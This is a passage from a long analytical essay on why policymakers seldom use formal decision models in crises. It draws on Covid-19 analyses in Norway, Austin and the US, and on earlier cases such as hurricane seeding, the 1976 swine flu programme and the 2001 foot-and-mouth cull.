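It is much harder to show that the work changed a decision. Norway had closed its schools and many businesses before the group existed, and "keep down" was already government policy by June. Ministers consulted the analysis, and it supported their policy. That support still has some value, because the analysis could have favoured a different policy. Erik Magnus Sæther, a member of the group, later reached a different conclusion with Løyland and Bugge in *An economic analysis indicates less strict infection control of COVID-19*.

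The Norwegian government also asked for economic analysis repeatedly. In November 2020 the health directorate wanted to know how a longer Christmas holiday would affect the economy. It set up a group under Holden on 17 November and had a report three days later. The report, *Samfunnsøkonomisk vurdering av smitteverntiltak under covid-19* (Helsedirektoratet, 2020), says that officials were to carry out such assessments whenever they changed or added a measure. In 2021 civil servants from five ministries and the public health institute wrote a common method for comparing the infections that a closure prevents with its cost to society. Norway's finance ministry (Finansdepartementet, 2021) offered it as a guide and as one part of the basis for decisions. The Danish government commissioned an economic report on reopening as an input to political negotiations. Both governments were consulting economic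 analysis, and neither promised to follow the results.

### Analyses without a client

Researchers elsewhere built decision models that were closer to textbook decision analysis than anything in Austin or Oslo. One group, at Stockholm University and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, used a program called DecideIT in an EU-supported project. *A risk-based decision framework for policy analysis of societal pandemic effects* (2023) describes applications to Botswana, Romania and Jordan, and a later one to Sweden's third wave. The analysts typically compared five levels of measures, from isolating cases to a partial lockdown. They scored each level on health, the economy, social effects and politics, and consulted stakeholders about how much weight each criterion should get.

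Each criterion divides into smaller ones, and the weights multiply. In the paper's example, social effects get 20% of the total weight and human rights get 25% of that, so human rights count for 5% of the decision. (The paper gives 10% because it mistakenly uses the weight for health instead of the one for social effects.) DecideIT's main attraction is that people don't have to give exact weights. They can state a range, or just say that health matters more than the economy, and that can be enough to choose between options. Suppose a partial lockdown scores 80 on health and 30 on the economy, while mild distancing scores 50 and 70. The lockdown comes out ahead whenever health gets more than about 57% of the weight, so ministers whose weights for health range from 60% to 75% don't need to agree on an exact number.

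The paper claims that the applications prove the framework's "feasibility in real-time policy-making". They show that analysts can run it during a pandemic, but not that any minister acted on a ranking. The evidence suggests that Swedish officials did not use a formal model. Danielson, who also worked on the project, admires Sweden's policy in *COVID-19 Policy Handling* (2022) and calls it an "implicit" use of multi-criteria analysis, in which officials weighed several goals at once. Most reports that a decision tool succeeded come from people who built it, and "applied in" a country may mean only that researchers analysed that country's choices.

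The largest American exercise drew on more expertise but had even less connection to an official who would use its results. At the end of May 2020 the ecologist Katriona Shea and colleagues invited modelling teams to compare four ways of reopening workplaces in an imaginary US county of 100,000 people: stay closed for six months, reopen when cases fell to 5% of their peak, reopen two weeks after the peak, or reopen at once. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023) reports the results from 16 teams and 17 models. Each team estimated infections, deaths, peak hospital numbers, the chance of a new outbreak and the days of closure.

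The teams submitted forecasts on 15 June, discussed them anonymously on 24 June and submitted again on 12 July. The discussion revealed that teams had counted "days closed" from different starting dates, and that one reopening rule, originally set at 1% of the peak, was so strict that in several models it never took effect. Without the discussion, these misunderstandings would have looked like scientific disagreement.

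The models differed enormously on how many people would fall ill but mostly agreed on the order of the options. Staying closed led to a median of about 8,500 infections, and reopening at once led to 48,100. The teams had hoped that the 5% rule would protect people nearly as well as staying closed, but it led to roughly 7,800 more infections while saving 55 days of closure, or about 140 infections for each day saved. Reopening two weeks after the peak saved another 33 days, with nearly 300 more infections for each. These figures are rough because they come from subtracting medians, but a county official could have used them. Shea's team left it to a decision maker to judge whether a day of open shops was worth 140 infections, and the exercise didn't have one.

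The exercise was also late. One option was to reopen on 15 May, but the invitation went out about two weeks after that date. The teams saw preliminary final results on 17 July, when many places had long since reopened. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, called the evidence "strong" and "timely", but they had collaborated on the study. The exercise's lasting use was as a rehearsal that helped lay the groundwork for the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a standing group of modelling teams. The hub has supplied projections to the CDC since December 2020 and produced repeat results on the Omicron variant just over two weeks apart, but its output is mainly predictive.

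Some decision analysis came even later. Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues (2021), in *Reopening California*, tested 78 reopening plans under a wide range of assumptions and found that fixed case thresholds might do worse than thresholds that change over time. They published the paper in October 2021, well after California had made its main reopening decisions.

### Client, objective, options, data

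| | Named client | Agreed objective | Short list of options | Data already collected | Furthest use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin's triggers | City leaders on the task force | Protect hospitals, then shorten restrictions | Four stages | Yes, daily admissions | Decisive for the stage, not for closures |
| Norway's costings | Finance and health ministers | Lowest cost to society, including health | A few strategies | Partly; the group estimated closure costs | Consulted |
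| DecideIT | A research project | Weights from stakeholders | Five levels of measures | Gathered during the project | Available |
| Shea's exercise | None | Five aims without weights | Four reopening rules | Yes | Available; CDC staff took part |
| UK alert levels | The prime minister | Broad aims, unranked | None tied to a level | Partly; no tracing data yet | Available, then set aside |

All the decision models had a short list of options, so that doesn't explain which analyses officials used. A short list is more like a requirement for doing the analysis at all. Shea's team stopped at four options because some models could not handle more.

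Austin and Norway differed in having a client who had asked a question and would have to act on the answer. A government that commissions an analysis probably already values analysis, so having a client may be partly a result of that attitude. The British alert levels had the most powerful client in the country, but that client had agreed to a number before anyone knew how to calculate it or what should follow from it. A client seems to help only when the objective is also settled.

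Austin was somewhat lucky in that, as Yang and colleagues recall, the pictures of overwhelmed hospitals in Italy and New York had created broad agreement that local authorities had to prevent the same thing while opening the economy as far as possible. Their team chose goals that city, state and federal governments could all accept, partly to avoid political and legal fights. But as the dispute over New Year dining shows, Texas and Austin could agree that hospitals mustn't overflow and still disagree about closing a restaurant to prevent it.

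Available data mattered most for speed. Austin's task force had been building a forecasting model on hospital admissions and discharges since April 2020, according to *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data*, while most American cities did not publish daily admissions. A trigger based on case counts would have been unreliable because they rose and fell with the amount of testing, and one based on deaths would have been late because deaths lagged infections by weeks. The British draft depended on tracing figures that did not exist yet. One of its criteria for leaving level 4 was whether tracers could cope with every new case, and the drafters noted beside it that there might be no data to check this on 1 June.

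## What happened to decision models in earlier crises?

Governments were handling emergencies without decision models long before Covid-19, though the circumstances varied. In one American crisis of the 1970s, the official in charge was a decision analyst. In another, the experts had probabilities in mind but didn't share them. In Britain in 2001, ministers did follow the models, and vets and modellers have argued ever since about whether they should have.

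### A decision analyst at the Price Commission

On 15 August 1971 President Richard Nixon froze American prices and wages. As City Journal's *Confessions of a Price Controller Revisited* recounts, Nixon chose C. Jackson Grayson, dean of the business school at Southern Methodist University, to lead a Price Commission that would manage prices after the freeze. Grayson's doctoral research at Harvard was on how oil and gas operators decide where to drill, which made him one of the first people to apply decision analysis to a real industry. His commission had a few weeks to write rules on which price rises to allow across the economy, and aimed to hold the average rise to about 2.5% a year.

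In the July 1973 Harvard Business Review, Grayson reported that he had deliberately made explicit use of "absolutely none" of the tools of management science. He gave five reasons: he was short of time, the data were hard to get, people in organisations resisted new methods, analysts took too long to answer questions, and they often simplified a problem so much that their answer no longer applied to it.

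Grayson also complained more broadly that management scientists used overly powerful tools on minor problems, left real variables out of messy ones, and blamed managers when nobody used the results, as the consultant Harvey Shycon summarised it in a column, *Perspectives on MS Applications*. Grayson wrote that managers and management scientists were "operating as two separate cultures". Keen (1975), in *A Clinical Approach to the Implementation of OR/MS/MIS Projects*, read this as the view of someone who had lost his faith. Grayson wanted to train both groups until they shared some skills. Keen doubted that this would work, since neither group had much time to learn the other's work and specialists are useful mainly because they specialise.

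The replies were mixed. Woolsey (1974), in *The Fifth Column*, joked that Grayson had made the profession sound as though it couldn't punch its way out of a paper bag, but admitted to an uneasy feeling that it was out of step with the people who needed its help. Grayson had denied that models would have improved his decisions, and Zeleny (1975), in *Managers without Management Science?*, asked, "How does he know?" Grayson had no other Price Commission to compare with his own. Zeleny thought managers could not rely on experience and intuition alone, although he conceded that this depended on the manager, the problem and the setting.

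Zeleny had a point, but so did Grayson, because the critics could not show that a model would have been ready in time. Grayson knew of the methods, so ignorance cannot explain why he did not use them. The case also shows that a model can do little when the question is badly chosen. After leaving office in early 1973, Grayson went around the country arguing that price controls cannot defeat inflation, as Time reported. The important choice was whether to have controls at all, and Nixon had made it before he appointed Grayson.

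### Whether to seed a hurricane

The hurricane case had a client, a complete model and time to build it, all of which the Price Commission lacked. In the 1960s American government scientists tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into their clouds. They hoped this would freeze water that was liquid below 0°C, disturb the ring of storms around the eye and so slow the strongest winds. After they seeded Hurricane Debbie in August 1969, its winds fell by 31% on one day and 15% on another. For safety, they seeded only storms with less than a 10% chance of coming near populated land within a day. The government therefore still had to decide whether to allow seeding of hurricanes heading for the coast.

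Ronald Howard, who had named decision analysis, studied the question at SRI with James Matheson and D. Warner North, and they published the results in *Science* in 1972. Debbie's two good days were weak evidence for seeding, because hurricanes also strengthen and weaken on their own. The team therefore started with three hypotheses: seeding usually weakens a storm, has no effect on average, or usually makes a storm worse. Before Debbie, they would have given these probabilities of 15%, 75% and 10%. After Debbie, the probabilities were 49%, 49% and 2%.

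They then worked out how a typical hurricane's winds might change in the last 12 hours before landfall. Property damage rises so steeply with wind speed that a 32% increase in wind more than triples the damage.

| Change in peak wind | Property damage ($ million) | Chance without seeding | Chance with seeding | Extra cost of government responsibility if seeded ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +32% | 335.8 | 5.4% | 3.8% | 167.9 |
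| +16% | 191.1 | 20.6% | 14.3% | 57.3 |
| None | 100.0 | 48.0% | 39.2% | 5.0 |
| −16% | 46.7 | 20.6% | 25.5% | 0 |
| −34% | 16.3 | 5.4% | 17.2% | 0 |

Multiplying damage by probability gives an expected loss of $116 million without seeding and about $94 million with it, including $250,000 for the seeding. If only property damage counts, seeding is clearly the better choice.

The last column, the cost of being held responsible, is the most original part of the analysis. If the government seeds a hurricane and it gets stronger, people will blame the government, even if the storm would have strengthened anyway. Seeding cuts the chance of a stronger storm from 26% to about 18%, but in that 18% of cases officials would face lawsuits and public anger that they would have avoided by doing nothing. Howard's team priced this as an addition to the damage, 50% for the worst outcome, 30% for the next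 and 5% if nothing changed. These additions raise the expected loss from seeding to about $111 million, still slightly less than the expected loss from not seeding. If officials had put the cost of responsibility about a third higher than the analysts did, the analysis would have favored leaving the storm alone.

The team recommended in its report that the government permit seeding in emergencies. They added that officials would still be responsible if they forbade it, because the coast would then face a higher chance of severe damage.

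Officials never acted on the recommendation. The project seeded its last hurricane, Ginger, in 1971, before the Science article appeared. According to NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, there were few suitable storms over the next few years, and the project then had to wait for new aircraft. NOAA's *30th Anniversary of Project STORMFURY evaluation article* describes growing public cynicism about weather control and dwindling federal funding. It's hard to say that anyone rejected the analysis, because no official who had it ever had to decide whether to seed a particular storm.

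The statistician Frederick Mosteller had reprinted the article and the letters it provoked in a book, but in *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification* he judged that this material fell far short of the cost-benefit study the government would need to decide how much to spend on weather research. Such a study would also have to count losses in one region that offset gains in another, and the cost of the resulting lawsuits.

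According to NOAA, observations of unseeded hurricanes had shown by the mid-1980s that they contain too much natural ice and too little supercooled water for seeding to have much effect, and that the encouraging results of the 1960s were probably natural variation. By the team's own figures, seeding that has no effect is about $23 million worse per storm than not seeding, almost entirely because of the responsibility cost. The analysts had put the chance that seeding has no effect at 49%, so the later evidence doesn't prove them wrong. But officials who were reluctant to seed avoided that loss without doing any calculation.

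### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. One recruit refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight hike and died. Laboratories found that he and several others had swine flu, a type of influenza that had rarely infected people since the 1920s. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the new virus, but investigators found no sign that it was spreading elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps or abroad.

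The federal health secretary, Joseph Califano, later commissioned an account of what happened next, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), which draws on interviews with most of the participants. On 10 March 1976 the CDC's vaccine advisers met in Atlanta. They had to decide quickly, because manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs and had already used their egg supplies on a different strain. Everybody agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most of the advisers seem to have privately put the chance somewhere between 2% and 20%, but nobody mentioned a figure at the meeting, because these were personal judgements, not scientific facts.

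One adviser, Russell Alexander, did ask, as a decision analyst would have, at what point the government should stop getting ready to vaccinate everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead, given the progress of the disease and of the preparations. According to a New York Times reporter who was there, nobody answered. David Sencer, the CDC's director, was chairing and didn't pursue it. His staff had considered stockpiling the day before and dismissed it, reasoning that a vaccine takes two weeks to bring immunity and that air travellers could carry flu across the country in that time. Sencer also heard a more political argument from a colleague, who imagined the public learning after a deadly pandemic that officials had made the vaccine and left it in the refrigerator.

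Sencer then wrote a nine-page memorandum that reached President Gerald Ford. It called the situation "go or no go" and listed four options, three of them framed to be easy to reject. The fourth was to vaccinate 213 million people in three months at a cost of $134 million, including $100 million for vaccine. This option combined two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers needed an order within about two weeks, but the decision to start vaccinating people could have waited for months.

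The estimate of the risk changed at each step as it moved up through the government. The advisers' private odds became a "strong possibility" in the memorandum. When David Mathews, the health secretary, asked an official for the probability, the official answered "Unknown". Mathews reasoned that this had to mean more than zero, and that no politician could tell voters after a disaster that the chance had been only 2% or 5%. That same day, five days after the meeting, he wrote to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Neustadt and Fineberg note that the advisers may have meant their figures to apply separately to the virus spreading and to its being severe. If so, an adviser who gave 2% to each put the chance of both at one in 2,500.

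Ford announced the programme on 24 March. Injections began on 1 October, after delays over children's doses and over who would pay if the vaccine hurt people. On 16 December the government suspended them to investigate reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis, among vaccinated people. More than 40 million Americans had received the vaccine by then, but the pandemic never came.

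Neustadt and Fineberg were most bothered that the government had set no agreed point at which to reconsider. Congress's auditors had recommended that such programmes include formal review points, and Sencer replied that officials had in effect held three reviews, in June, July and December. In *Reflections*, the book's closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg accept only the December one. Ford had attached no conditions to the programme in March, and in the summer his advisers could tell him only that a pandemic was still possible, with the probability unknown. That had been true in March too, so it gave him no reason to change course. Neustadt and Fineberg thought Sencer could have ordered the vaccine at once and made injections depend on a trigger everyone would understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Some sceptical state officials told them that their states could have planned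 and vaccinated within two months if the virus had reappeared. That is easy to claim afterwards, and air travel can spread a flu virus in much less than two months.

They would have liked the experts to give probabilities, because two people who give different numbers have to explain why. But Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the senior health official above him, were proud of having refused to give any, even to the president. Reuel Stallones, one of the advisers, explained the meeting's logic with a grid of four boxes. With a programme, public health is safe whether or not a pandemic comes. Without one, it is safe if no pandemic comes, but a pandemic causes avoidable harm. The programme is never the worse choice on this grid, so the odds don't matter. The odds do matter if the vaccine can do harm, or if the work displaces other health programmes, as some CDC staff feared it would.

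Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) did publish a full cost-benefit analysis. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, to estimate how likely an epidemic was and what it would be like. Some of the experts who had advised the CDC took part, a few weeks after the meeting at which they had offered no numbers. The estimated cost of an unchecked epidemic was more than $6 billion. If the chance of an epidemic was 10%, and buying and giving the vaccine each cost 50 cents per person, offering it to everybody was not the best use of the money. A programme for adults aged 25 and over would be worth its cost if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine.

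A rough calculation shows why the advisers' private estimates of the chance of an epidemic were worth having. At $1 a head, vaccinating 213 million people costs $213 million. If the vaccine prevented the entire $6 billion loss, the programme would pay for itself whenever the chance of an epidemic was above about 3.6%. If it prevented half the loss, that threshold would be 7.1%. The advisers' estimates ranged from 2% to 20%, so they agreed on the programme even though, by this calculation, some of their estimates justified the cost and others didn't. The calculation leaves out side effects, which nobody had foreseen.

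Schoenbaum and colleagues published on 30 September 1976. The first injections took place the next day, six months after Ford's announcement.

Sencer never accepted that the decision was wrong. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) argued that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to do too little. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended a policy of "wait and see" for the same outbreak. According to Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, the WHO was cautious because its members had limited ability to produce vaccine, so its caution is not evidence that it had weighed the odds any better.

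### Plans for a worse pandemic, 2009

By 2009 many governments had detailed pandemic plans, but they had written them for one threat, H5N1 avian influenza, which had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. The new H1N1 virus that appeared in Mexico and the United States that April turned out to be far milder in most people, and the plans did not suit it.

The WHO's pandemic alert scale was part of the problem. Its six phases measured how widely a virus had spread and took no account of how sick it made people. The WHO declared the top phase on 11 June, which committed several governments to buying vaccine under contracts they had signed in advance. Inside Story reported that two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, blamed the overreaction on the WHO's "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans". They also complained that the WHO had dropped severe disease from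 its definition of a pandemic shortly before H1N1 arrived.

Officials loosened the plans during the outbreak. Australia's plan moved from delaying the virus to containing it and then to sustaining the health system, but none of these stages suited a disease that was mild for most people and dangerous for a few. In June the government added a stage called "Protect", which focused on people at high risk. In the United States, the CDC advised schools with cases to close for up to 14 days, then withdrew the advice within days, on 5 May. By then hundreds of schools had closed, and researchers later found that the local triggers for closing were inconsistent.

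British officials prepared in July for a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths, and the country recorded 457. The government had agreed to buy vaccine for the whole population from two companies. One contract had a break clause that allowed the government to cancel, but the other did not, so officials had to negotiate a smaller order. A break clause is a modest version of what Alexander had asked for in 1976, which was a point agreed beforehand at which the buyer could change course.

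England also had a working decision model during the pandemic. Marc Baguelin, John Edmunds (who later advised on Covid-19) and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to weekly case numbers and used it to compare ways of using the vaccine. They estimated that vaccinating people at high risk would prevent about 45 deaths and save about 2,900 QALYs, which made it very likely to be good value if the price of the vaccine was treated as already spent. They found that the best next step was to vaccinate schoolchildren. The health service did begin with high-risk groups, as most planners would have done without a model, but it then chose children under five, who were being hospitalized most often. The analysis came after the expensive decision about how much vaccine to buy.

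How far the plans overshot is still debatable. *Heading Off the Next Pandemic* compares about 18,500 deaths worldwide in the 2009 pandemic with 1 million in 1968–69 and 50 million in 1918–20. But the 18,500 figure includes only laboratory-confirmed deaths. In 2012 a team led by the CDC estimated that between 151,700 and 575,400 people had died in the first year, most of them under 65. Harvey Fineberg, whose book on swine flu came out in 1978, chaired the 2011 review of the WHO's performance. The reviewers found the alert phases needlessly complex and criticised the WHO for having no consistent measure of severity.

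### Foot-and-mouth disease, 2001

British vets confirmed foot-and-mouth disease at an Essex abattoir on 20 February 2001. The virus spreads fast among cattle, sheep and pigs, and a country that has it loses most of its export trade in livestock and meat. Three days later the government banned the movement of animals, but dealers had already carried infected sheep through markets across the country. The standard response was to kill the animals on infected farms and on farms known to have had contact with them, but cases kept climbing through March.

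In late March the government's chief scientific adviser, David King, brought together several groups of modellers. One came from Imperial College London and included Neil Ferguson, who would lead the Covid-19 forecasts of March 2020. The groups compared faster slaughter on infected farms, culling on neighbouring farms, and vaccination in a ring around each outbreak. Ferguson, Christl Donnelly and Roy Anderson predicted that faster slaughter would only slow the epidemic, and that controlling it quickly would require culling or vaccinating around each outbreak. They expected culling to work better than vaccination.

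Ministers acted on this advice within days. The new targets were to kill animals on infected farms within 24 hours of a report, and animals on every neighbouring farm within 48 hours. This was a rare case of models changing policy during an emergency. The epidemic shrank from April, and vets found the last infected farm, the 2,026th, on 30 September. By the official count, the authorities killed more than 6 million animals. The epidemic cost taxpayers about £3 billion and private businesses about £5 billion, much of it in tourism, because the authorities had closed footpaths and told people to stay away from the countryside.

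The sharpest criticism came in 2006 from three veterinary scientists, Paul Kitching, Michael Thrusfield and Nick Taylor, who put the number of dead animals at about 10 million. They called the models unvalidated and the episode an abuse of modelling in the interests of "scientific opportunism". They argued that the models relied too much on the distance between farms, when vets visiting the farms could often see how the virus had travelled and which neighbours were at little risk. The neighbour cull therefore destroyed many healthy herds. In late April 2001 the government relaxed the policy slightly, letting vets spare cattle on neighbouring farms with good precautions against infection.

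The critics' best argument is that new infections peaked before the neighbour cull could have had any effect. Reported cases peaked in the last days of March, and an infected farm usually took a week or more to show signs and report them, so new infections must have peaked around 20 March. In that case, the movement ban and faster slaughter on infected farms would explain why the epidemic began to decline.

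In October 2001 Ferguson, Donnelly and Anderson defended the wider culls with a reanalysis of the foot-and-mouth epidemic that used records from every livestock farm in Britain. They concluded that the culls had been essential to the control achieved, and that the epidemic would have been much smaller if the government had applied the best measures earlier and more strictly. In 2008 Michael Tildesley and colleagues found that a model of the type used in 2001 correctly picked out the individual farms that became infected only 5% to 15% of the time. Two runs of the same model matched each other no more often, so the low score reflects how much chance affects where the virus spreads next. The model could still be a fair guide to the epidemic as a whole.

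The dates are strong evidence against the claim that the neighbour cull made the epidemic start to decline, but weaker evidence against the claim that it shortened the epidemic, which went on for another six months. The modellers' evidence that the cull shortened the epidemic comes from models much like the ones used to recommend it, so it will not persuade anyone who already distrusted those models.

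Both sides mostly argued about how many farms would be infected under each policy. The predictive models compared the options by the number of farms infected or culled, and left out the losses to hotels and pubs and the distress of farmers who watched healthy herds die. Nobody asked how many extra infected farms it would be worth accepting to keep the countryside open, although tourism lost about as much as farming did.

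### The five cases compared

The analyses were repeatedly badly timed. The hurricane analysis came out after the last seeding flight, the swine flu analysis a day before the first injection, and the English vaccine model after the government had placed its order. Only the 2001 modellers gave ministers an answer while they were still looking for one. Governments also often overlooked the option of deciding in stages. Sencer treated ordering vaccine and using it as a single decision, and in 2009 the WHO's move to its top alert phase committed several governments to buying vaccine before anyone knew how severe the disease was.

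The cases differ most in who asked for the analysis and what they could do with the answer. Grayson had the skill and the authority but no time. Howard's team had a client, but no threatening hurricane forced the client to choose. Sencer had experts who could have estimated the odds, but he preferred not to ask them to. In 2001 King had direct access to ministers, a single objective that nobody in the room disputed, and a recommendation officials could carry out the same week.

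## Why do policymakers leave the models aside?

Officials in most of these crises chose without a decision model, including some who knew the method or had experts at hand. Most of the explanations given by researchers and officials fall into six groups. Officials had too little time. Experienced people act on the first workable option they think of. The plan they had prepared was for a different crisis. Officials distrusted models, or had no staff who could interpret them. Decision analysts were absent. Finally, politicians invite blame when they state how much of one goal they would give up for another.

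Several of these explanations can be true of the same government, but the evidence supports some better than others. Most of it comes from interviews about Covid-19. The interviewers asked about scientific evidence and predictive models, so their results bear only indirectly on decision analysis.

### Too little time

For *Challenges to Evidence-Informed Decision-Making in the Context of Pandemics*, Vickery, Atkinson and colleagues (2022) interviewed 27 science advisers in 11 countries between December 2020 and May 2021. Nearly three-quarters worried about the volume of new and changing evidence, which was often too much to keep up with. An adviser in Ghana said officials would normally run pilot tests and consult the people affected before introducing a new measure, but had skipped or rushed these steps. An adviser in Denmark sometimes heard the phrase "better than nothing".

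A smaller study in British Columbia, *The use of evidence to guide decision-making during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Brubacher, Lovato and colleagues, 2024), had similar findings. It drew on conversations with 18 informants, 13 of them provincial or regional health officials. One researcher thought officials had made some decisions so quickly that they were "intuitive decisions" and not necessarily based on evidence.

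Officials also need time to read an analysis. *Visual preferences for communicating in crises* (Hadley, Rich and colleagues, 2024) reports the views of policymakers, advisers and modellers in 13 countries. One participant said that policymakers had no time for "long-winded answers". Officials in Hong Kong and mainland China found wide ranges of uncertainty confusing and kept asking what the estimates meant for policy. Advisers in New Zealand called the vaguest charts "crayon diagrams".

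This is partly an argument for decision analysis, because its main result is short. An official could have read Shea and colleagues' ranking of reopening options in a minute.

Lack of time does not seem to be the main obstacle, because some governments still did without decision analysis after the first rush of the pandemic. British ministers had no estimate of a lockdown's economic cost in September 2020, six months after the first one. Norway's expert group produced its first report in 13 days, so it could have produced a dozen in that time. In the United States, too, decision analysts were not involved in setting policy "during much of" the pandemic, according to Dillon, Bier and colleagues (2023) in *Closing the Gap Between Decision Analysis and Policy Analysts*.

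*Canadian public health experiences during COVID-19* (Cotton, LaBarge and Nordstrom, 2025) reports interviews with 25 senior public health officials and advisers at the local, provincial and national levels. At first they worked from what they called first principles, such as isolating the sick, and from lessons of earlier outbreaks such as SARS in 2003. As the months passed and they had more time, they turned to local data, predictive models and expert summaries of the research. But one of them said that "data and evidence never tell you what to do," and the interviewees still described weighing the options as a matter of values and judgement, which officials and political leaders talked through together.

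Lack of time explains the first weeks of the pandemic, and it was one of Grayson's reasons for doing without models at the Price Commission, but it doesn't explain the second year. It could be argued that each new variant left governments short of time again, and Danielson et al. (2023), who built one of the decision models of the period, concede that the usual methods are quite limited when reliable data are missing, as they always are in an ongoing pandemic. But the choices changed much less than the virus did. Governments were still deciding about schools, restaurants and gatherings in the autumn of 2020, and a model built over the summer would have needed new inputs but not a new structure.

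### The first workable option

People who must decide within seconds seem to use a different method. In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues began studying fire officers for the US Army. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), they interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult or unusual incident from beginning to end, and the interviewers then went back over it to find decision points, or moments when the officer could have done something else. They found 156 decision points in 32 incidents, and the officers had made 78% of these decisions in under a minute.

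The officer compared two or more options at only 18 of the 156 decision points, just under 12%. At 127 points, or 81%, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and did what that type called for. At the other 11, the officer had to invent a response. Most of the officers did not feel that they had made decisions at all.

One officer arrived at a highway overpass where a semi-conscious woman was dangling from the supports of a sign while two firefighters held on to her. The officer thought of the standard rescue harness, pictured the crew fitting it, and realised that it fastened from the front while the woman was face down. A second standard device had the same drawback. The officer then thought of the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten from behind, and ordered one. All this took less than a minute, and the officer never weighed two options against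 each other. The belt turned out to be too big, and the woman slipped out of it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realised only afterwards that a rope around her wrists would have been better.

Klein's team called this recognition-primed decision making. An experienced person recognises the type of situation, thinks of a workable option straight away, imagines carrying it out, and looks for another only if they foresee a problem. A fire officer who decides this way always has an option ready, which matters when the fire is growing.

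The finding is fairly strong as a description of how fire officers work, because the interviewers looked first for signs that officers had deliberately compared options and considered other accounts only when they found none. But they relied on officers' memories. They also had to suggest some of the alternatives themselves, including ones that only a novice would have considered, and they didn't formally check whether two people would classify the same decision the same way. They didn't judge whether the officers chose well.

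One fire in the sample, which burned for almost a week at an oil pumping station, was more like a national crisis than a house fire is. Several fire departments responded, nobody was clearly in charge at first, and none of the local officers had dealt with anything like it. Officers there compared options at 8 of 22 decision points (36%), against 7% elsewhere in the sample. All nine decisions that took more than five minutes came from this fire, and the officers eventually called in consultants. Klein's team suspected that the comparing had as much to do with deciding in a group as with the problem itself. Either way, fire officers deliberated more when the crisis was long, unfamiliar and shared between organisations.

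Ministers also lack the experience that makes recognition work. The officers had seen so many fires that single cases had merged into general types, and an officer relied on one particular past incident only three times. Klein's team expected less experienced people to lean more on single cases. American officials seem to have done this in 1976, when a new flu virus made them think of 1918. Hardly any politician has managed a pandemic, so a minister who trusts instinct is relying on one or two remembered examples.

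Evidence also suggests that policymakers will compare options when given them. Interviewees in France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Britain and Colombia told Hadley's team that modellers had presented "options" or "scenarios", often as the same curve drawn under different assumptions, and decision-makers in many countries took to them easily. Recognition probably explains how officials decide in the first hours or days of a crisis, and which options they think of first, but it can't explain why nobody compared the options later.

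### A plan for a different crisis

Britain used an influenza strategy against a coronavirus, and in 2009 governments responded to a mild influenza with plans for a deadly one. These mismatches did real damage, but they explain why the plans failed better than they explain why officials went without formal analysis. Shearer and colleagues point out that national pandemic plans covered many possible measures, often with only unspecific recommendations about when to use them. The plans seldom contained a decision model that officials could have rejected as designed for the wrong disease.

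New Zealand's government also started with the wrong plan, but it still used models. Pepin, Carlisle and colleagues (2024), in *Effective use of models in intelligence-to-decision workflows*, interviewed 41 researchers, managers and policymakers there who work on human, animal or environmental health. The country's pandemic plans assumed mitigation, but in March 2020 the government moved towards eliminating the virus. Decision-makers asked the modellers one simple question, whether to continue with elimination. The modellers adapted epidemic models from other countries, estimated the effects of a poorly controlled wave, and compared elimination with mitigation.

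Before Covid-19, the government had recently used models against *Mycoplasma bovis*, a bacterium that infects cattle. Those models couldn't predict a human pandemic, but the work had given officials useful practice in putting questions to modellers and acting on the answers. The Covid-19 modelling was still mostly predictive, with no stated weights for lives and livelihoods. Even so, a government can prepare a way of working with modellers that will carry over to a new disease, which a detailed plan usually won't.

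### Distrust, and nobody to interpret

Nearly all the New Zealand interviewees thought highly of models, and 33 of the 41 called them useful for comparing ways to control a disease. But everyone in the sample had already worked on applying models to real decisions, so the sample leaves out officials who exclude modellers altogether. Asked what gave people confidence in a model, interviewees most often mentioned a trusted personal relationship between the scientist and the decision-maker. They also mentioned accurate past predictions, peer review, and having taken part in building the model.

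Officials elsewhere were more divided. A Canadian local official recalled a cabinet minister who reportedly did not trust the modelling and wanted to wait and see whether the predicted wave came. In British Columbia, one official said models had helped sustain public support for the response, while another called them "vastly overused". Distrust can also last a long time. Several of the New Zealanders cited the British foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, two decades earlier, as a reason not to let modellers turn their own results into policy.

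The usual remedy is a go-between whom both sides trust, often called a knowledge broker. During the Covid-19 response in New Zealand, the Treasury lent the modelling teams several employees with strong quantitative skills who knew how government worked. A dedicated communicator carried questions and answers between modellers and policymakers at least once a week early on, and sometimes daily. An advisory group of public health experts interpreted the results, and interviewees thought this had prevented some nonsensical policies.

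Some people trust models too much. One of Hadley's interviewees worried that models "can be very persuasive to people who are not modellers", especially with colourful moving maps. British ministers relied heavily on epidemic models but still had no decision analysis, so distrust of predictions can't be the main reason it was missing there.

Decision analysts can also respond to sceptics by rerunning the calculation with the sceptics' own numbers, as Phillips did for the company directors. A minister who doubts a forecast on a slide can't do this, but decision analysis allows it only if someone is in the room to change the numbers.

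### Analysts outside the room

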